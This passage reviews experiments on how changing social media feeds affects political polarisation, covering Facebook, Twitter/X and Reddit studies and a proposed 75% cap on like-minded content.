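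The surveys covered eight attitudes, including affective polarisation, how extreme people's views were, and their beliefs about election misconduct. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, 0.056, suggested that people's votes and opinions of the candidates had become slightly more partisan, but it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight.

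For affective polarisation, that limit of 0.12 standard deviations is roughly four degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth towards a party. People who answered similar questions for *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* in 2024 felt on average 40 degrees warmer towards their own party than towards the other, with a standard deviation of 35, so an effect of that size would have narrowed the gap to about 36 degrees.

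The surveys show no sign that people went elsewhere for the partisan news they were missing, which might have explained why their attitudes didn't change. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out even a small change (0.07 standard deviations) in how much people said they used like-minded outlets outside Facebook.

### How a cap would differ

The experiment reduced like-minded content regardless of how much a person had seen before, whereas a 75% cap would leave most feeds unchanged. In 2020, 20.6% of US users got more than 75% of their feed from like-minded sources. Even if these users had seen only like-minded content, reducing it to 75% would have lowered the average across all users by only 0.206 × 25, or about 5 percentage points. If their feeds were 85% like-minded on average, the reduction would be about 2 points. The experiment's reduction of 17.5 points had no measurable effect on attitudes,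 so a 75% cap would probably not have had one on the average user either.

The ceiling of 5 points applies to a cap on everything in the feed. For a cap on political posts alone, the ceiling is about 7 points, because 29% of users got more than 75% of those posts from their own side. A rule that ignored neutral sources might affect half of all users, so its ceiling would be higher still.

A cap could still affect the people whose feeds it changes most, and an average would hide this. But the experiment probably changed those people's feeds by more than a cap would. If the downranking removed the same third of like-minded posts from every feed, a feed that had been 90% like-minded fell to about 61%, well below the 75% that a cap would allow. Nyhan and colleagues checked whether people who had previously seen more like-minded content responded differently. This and similar checks produced 272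 subgroup estimates, none of them statistically significant. But subgroup estimates are less precise than those for the whole sample, so the study could have missed a modest effect on people with very one-sided feeds.

A cap is stronger in another respect. With only two political groups, a 75% cap guarantees the other side a quarter of the feed, whereas Facebook mostly replaced like-minded posts with other posts from people's friends, pages and groups, few of which leaned towards the other side.

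Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons why attitudes didn't change. Politics is a small part of what people see on Facebook, and they get most of their political information elsewhere. The election was also bitterly contested, and few people change their minds at such times. These reasons also apply to a cap on a social media feed, but the first applies less to a news site, which carries far more politics.

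Nyhan and colleagues also warn that showing people less like-minded content might not undo the effects of years of seeing it. For ethical reasons they tested only a reduction, so nobody knows whether an increase would have made people more polarised. The later experiment on X did find that switching the algorithm on and switching it off had asymmetric effects. If years of Facebook had fixed people's views, newer users would probably have responded more than long-standing ones. Nyhan and colleagues found no such difference when they checked, but they still call for experiments on new users.

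### Adding content from the other side

Most of the freed space in the 2020 experiment went to neutral sources, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people react to much more content from the other side. Two earlier experiments added such content directly.

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, studied Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. In autumn 2017 they offered randomly chosen members of each group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the messages and identifying an animal whose picture the account posted twice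 a day and later deleted.

On a seven-point scale of policy opinions, Republicans who got the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than other Republicans, with a margin of error from about 0.03 to 0.21. Democrats who got the offer moved 0.02 points in a liberal direction, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Bail and colleagues also report a shift of 0.60 points for the 53 Republicans who answered every question about the messages correctly. The method assumes that the offer affected only those who complied with it, so it attributes the whole overall shift of 0.12 points to them. Each must have moved by 0.19 points if everyone who followed the account counts as complying, and by 0.60 if only the most attentive do. The estimate rises because the same shift is divided among fewer people, so the rise is not separate evidence that reading more of the messages caused a stronger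 backlash.

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) found no backlash among Facebook users who were offered news from the other side. In February and March 2018, 37,494 US users took a survey. Near the end, a random third saw buttons for subscribing to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and the *New York Times*. Another third saw buttons for four conservative outlets, such as Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, and the rest saw none. Participants got no reward for subscribing and could unsubscribe at any time. Of those offered outlets from the other side, 48% subscribed to at least one, compared with 59% of those offered outlets from their own side.

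Levy tracked some participants' feeds and browsing through an extension on their computers. Over the next two weeks, participants who had been offered opposing outlets saw 31 more posts from those outlets than the control group did. They also visited the outlets' websites 79% more often, about three times instead of fewer than two.

About two months after the offer, 17,635 people took a second survey. People offered opposing outlets scored 0.03 standard deviations lower on affective polarisation than people offered outlets from their own side, and the gap in their warmth towards the two parties was 0.58 degrees narrower. For those who subscribed, Levy estimates differences of 0.06 standard deviations and 0.96 degrees, using the same kind of calculation as Bail and colleagues. Opinions about policy and politicians did not detectably change.

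Both differences could arise because outlets on people's own side made them more hostile. Levy's comparisons with the control group suggest that the opposing outlets were mainly responsible. But those comparisons are less reliable because 49% of the control group took the second survey, compared with 46% of the others.

In Levy's control group, about 17% of the partisan news in people's Facebook feeds came from the other side. Levy estimates that raising this to 50% would narrow the gap in warmth by about 3.9 degrees, though this estimate is only marginally significant. If the effect is proportional, capping each side at 75% of partisan news would raise the average reader's share from the other side from 17% to 25% and narrow that reader's gap by about one degree. For a reader who saw nothing from the other side, the gap would narrow by about three degrees.

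In the experiment, Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets they had subscribed to than from subscribed outlets on their own side. This was the main reason people offered opposing outlets saw only 31 extra posts from them, while people offered outlets on their own side saw 64. A cap would limit this kind of filtering. But Levy points out that changing the algorithm would achieve little for people who subscribe only to their own side's outlets, because it would have nothing else to show them.

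### Why the two experiments disagree

The main results conflict less than they first seem to, because they concern different kinds of polarisation. Bail and colleagues measured opinions about policy, while Levy found an improvement in feelings about the parties. In Levy's index, the answers that changed most were to a question about whether people found it difficult to see things from each party's point of view. Levy suggests that participants learned some of the other side's arguments, which made its supporters seem more reasonable, but did not find the arguments important enough to change their own positions.

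Republicans' opinions hardened on Twitter while opinions on Facebook stayed the same, and this difference still needs explaining. In the Facebook study, Levy checked whether liberals' or conservatives' opinions moved away from those of the outlets they had been offered, and found no sign that they did.

One difference was the source of the messages. The Twitter accounts reposted politicians and opinion leaders as well as news, and Bail and colleagues acknowledge that such people are more polarised than ordinary voters. Levy thinks that people may find opposing leaders more upsetting than opposing news outlets, and *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* also notes this difference. If this is the right explanation, the same cap could have different effects on different platforms. On a newspaper's site, it would show readers journalism from the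 other side. X's algorithmic feeds in 2023 contained more than twice as many posts from political activists as from news organisations, so a cap there would show readers many posts by opposing activists.

Whether people choose to see opposing news may also matter. Bail and colleagues paid people to follow a Twitter account they had not chosen and then quizzed them on it. In Levy's experiment, a conservative who disliked MSNBC could decline to subscribe, so the people who saw opposing news were those willing to see it. A compulsory cap would be more like the Twitter experiment because it would also show opposing news to unwilling readers. However, nobody would pay them to read it, and most could scroll past.

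The Twitter accounts also posted far more, at 24 messages a day, whereas Levy's participants saw about two extra posts a day from opposing outlets, at least on their computers. A little opposing content might soften people's feelings while a lot irritates them, but this is a guess because neither experiment varied the amount.

Finally, opposing views may not have caused the backlash. Bail and colleagues could not rule out that Republicans were reacting to seeing more politics of any kind, or more messages from women and ethnic minorities. Their result for Republicans also comes from 542 people, far fewer than Levy surveyed. It shows that a backlash is possible, but not that every feed that adds opposing content is likely to cause one.

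### Five new rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested whether a redesigned feed could reduce hostility over a longer period. The study team chose three new rankings through a competition among researchers and added two of its own. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a browser extension either applied one of the five rankings to each participant's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds or left them unchanged. The sample was 9,386 US adults who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer.

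Two of the five rankings moved up posts and comments already in the feed that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One of these also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage. A third replaced some political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for slavery. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from 95 reliable outlets, in the mix of left-leaning, moderate and right-leaning sources described earlier.

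In the table, affective polarisation and user experience are in standard deviations, and the last three columns show the change in minutes a day. A dagger marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Constructive posts up, hostile posts down | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
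| Posts that defy stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Posts that both parties value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| News added | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, which the researchers compare with a long-run rise of about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States. About half of the change may have come from people feeling cooler towards their own party, although neither half is statistically significant on its own. People also count as less polarised if they come to dislike both parties equally, which few people who worry about polarisation would want.

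### Adding news from diverse outlets

Of the five rankings, the one that added news is the most relevant to caps, because it drew ordinary news from left-leaning, moderate and right-leaning outlets in set proportions. Its estimated effect on affective polarisation was the largest of the five, and close to what Levy found after offering people opposing outlets. But the estimates are too imprecise to rank. Even the difference between this effect and the smallest, which came from showing posts that both parties value, could easily be chance.

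The amount of opposing content was also far below what a cap would require. News could make up at most 15% of a person's posts, and only a quarter of the sources leaned towards the other side. If the selection had kept that balance, at most about 4% of a Democrat's feed would have been added news from right-leaning outlets, whereas a 75% cap on two groups would require 25%. Half the added news came from moderate outlets, which may have had as much effect as the opposing ones.

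The researchers designed this ranking to inform people, but it did not improve their scores at telling true headlines from false ones. Levy also found no strong effects on political knowledge. So in both experiments, seeing more news may have softened people's feelings about the other party without measurably increasing what they knew.

Adding news had the worst effect of the five on an index of participants' recent experiences on social media, which covered, for instance, whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. The index fell by 0.068 standard deviations, which is small but larger than the improvement in affective polarisation. The researchers don't know why it fell, but they mention earlier findings that negative news puts people in a bad mood.

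Adding news reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.38 minutes a day, about 7% of the 5.5-minute average. Time on X rose by 0.19 minutes, about 6%, though the increase was only marginally significant. The changes across the three platforms nearly cancelled out. The extension changed all three feeds at once, so some people may have moved from one platform to another. A company that made the change alone might lose more of its users' time than these figures suggest, because its rivals' feeds would stay the same.

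The effect on hostility is also uncertain. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one modest result at the 5% level is less convincing than if they had tested only one. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, though about the same proportion dropped out of each group. Among people who had not used X before the new rankings began, the reduction was only 0.015 standard deviations and not statistically significant, so the benefit may be limited to users of X. But the extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so a ranking that also covered phones might have had a larger effect.

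### Could the 2020 experiment have missed a small effect?

Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but not one as small as 0.03. The results from 2020 and 2024 are therefore compatible. Cutting like-minded content may have reduced affective polarisation by about as much as the new rankings did, without the main analysis detecting it.

The chance that the study missed a small effect depends on the analysis. Nyhan and colleagues calculate that, among the participants themselves, they could have detected an effect on affective polarisation as small as 0.019 standard deviations. Their main estimates, however, weight participants so that the sample resembles Facebook's users as a whole, and for most attitudes those estimates rule out only effects larger than about 0.1 standard deviations. The weighted analysis could therefore have missed an effect of 0.03.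 The unweighted analysis would have been more likely to detect it, and its results were very similar. The safest reading is that the effect in 2020 was between zero and very small.

An effect of 0.03 standard deviations is about one degree on the 100-degree scale, too small a change to notice in a friend. It could still be worth having if a platform could produce it in many millions of users at little cost and keep it up for years. The 2024 experiment gives some evidence that the effect can last, since participants' feelings were still slightly better after three or four months of the new rankings. A review cited in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* found that one-off treatments, such as a single conversation or video, narrowed the gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but there are serious doubts about how long those gains last.

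### Changing the hostility instead of the side

A feed can become less hostile without any change in its political balance. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describe the ten-day experiment on X in which a browser extension moved hostile posts up or down. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up a third of the political posts participants saw and about 11% of everything in their feeds.

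After three days with their normal feeds, one group of participants spent a week with the hostile posts moved far down the feed, which cut the number they saw by 91%. By the end they felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did. Another group saw 23% more hostile posts than its own control group and ended up 2.5 degrees cooler. The margins of error on both figures are wide enough that the ranges nearly reach zero, which may be why a large cut and a fairly small increase appear to have had effects of similar size.

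Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so we do not know whether the change in feeling lasted. They had asked participants to use X only through a web browser, where the extension could control the feed. This may help explain why the effect was larger than in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, whose participants could still use their phones. The two studies also used different measures. The 2.1 degrees is the change in warmth towards the other party alone, while the 1.5 degrees is the change in the gap in warmth between the two parties.

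The 2020 experiment reduced hostility much less: cutting like-minded posts lowered uncivil content only from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed, or by about a tenth. "Uncivil" and "hostile" are defined differently, but if hostile posts are what make people dislike the other party, this contrast may explain the different results, because Facebook's change left most of those posts in place.

A cap might also leave the number of hostile posts a reader sees unchanged. Suppose a Republican reader sees 30 political posts a day, ten of them hostile, and a cap replaces six posts from the reader's own side with six from the other side. If the new posts are hostile as often as the ones they replace, the reader still sees ten hostile posts a day.

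The effect of hostile posts may depend on which side they come from. Piccardi and colleagues added hostile posts from the participant's own side, so attacks on the other party seem to be enough to make people colder towards it. A cap would remove some of these attacks, but the replacements might include attacks on r's own party, which the experiment did not test separately. A cap would therefore work best if it replaced r's most hostile Republican posts with civil Democratic ones, but a rule that counts only political sides can't ensure this.

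Making a feed less hostile may also have little effect on engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. They conclude that any loss of engagement would be small, but this is less certain than they suggest. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group. A fall of more than a third would matter to any platform, and the experiment was too small to establish whether the fall was real.

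The method needs no labels for left and right, and it moves posts down without deleting them. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship made them careful not to remove anything. But someone still has to decide what counts as hostile. If a platform downranked "support for undemocratic candidates", another of the eight attitudes, those candidates' supporters would soon dispute the definition.
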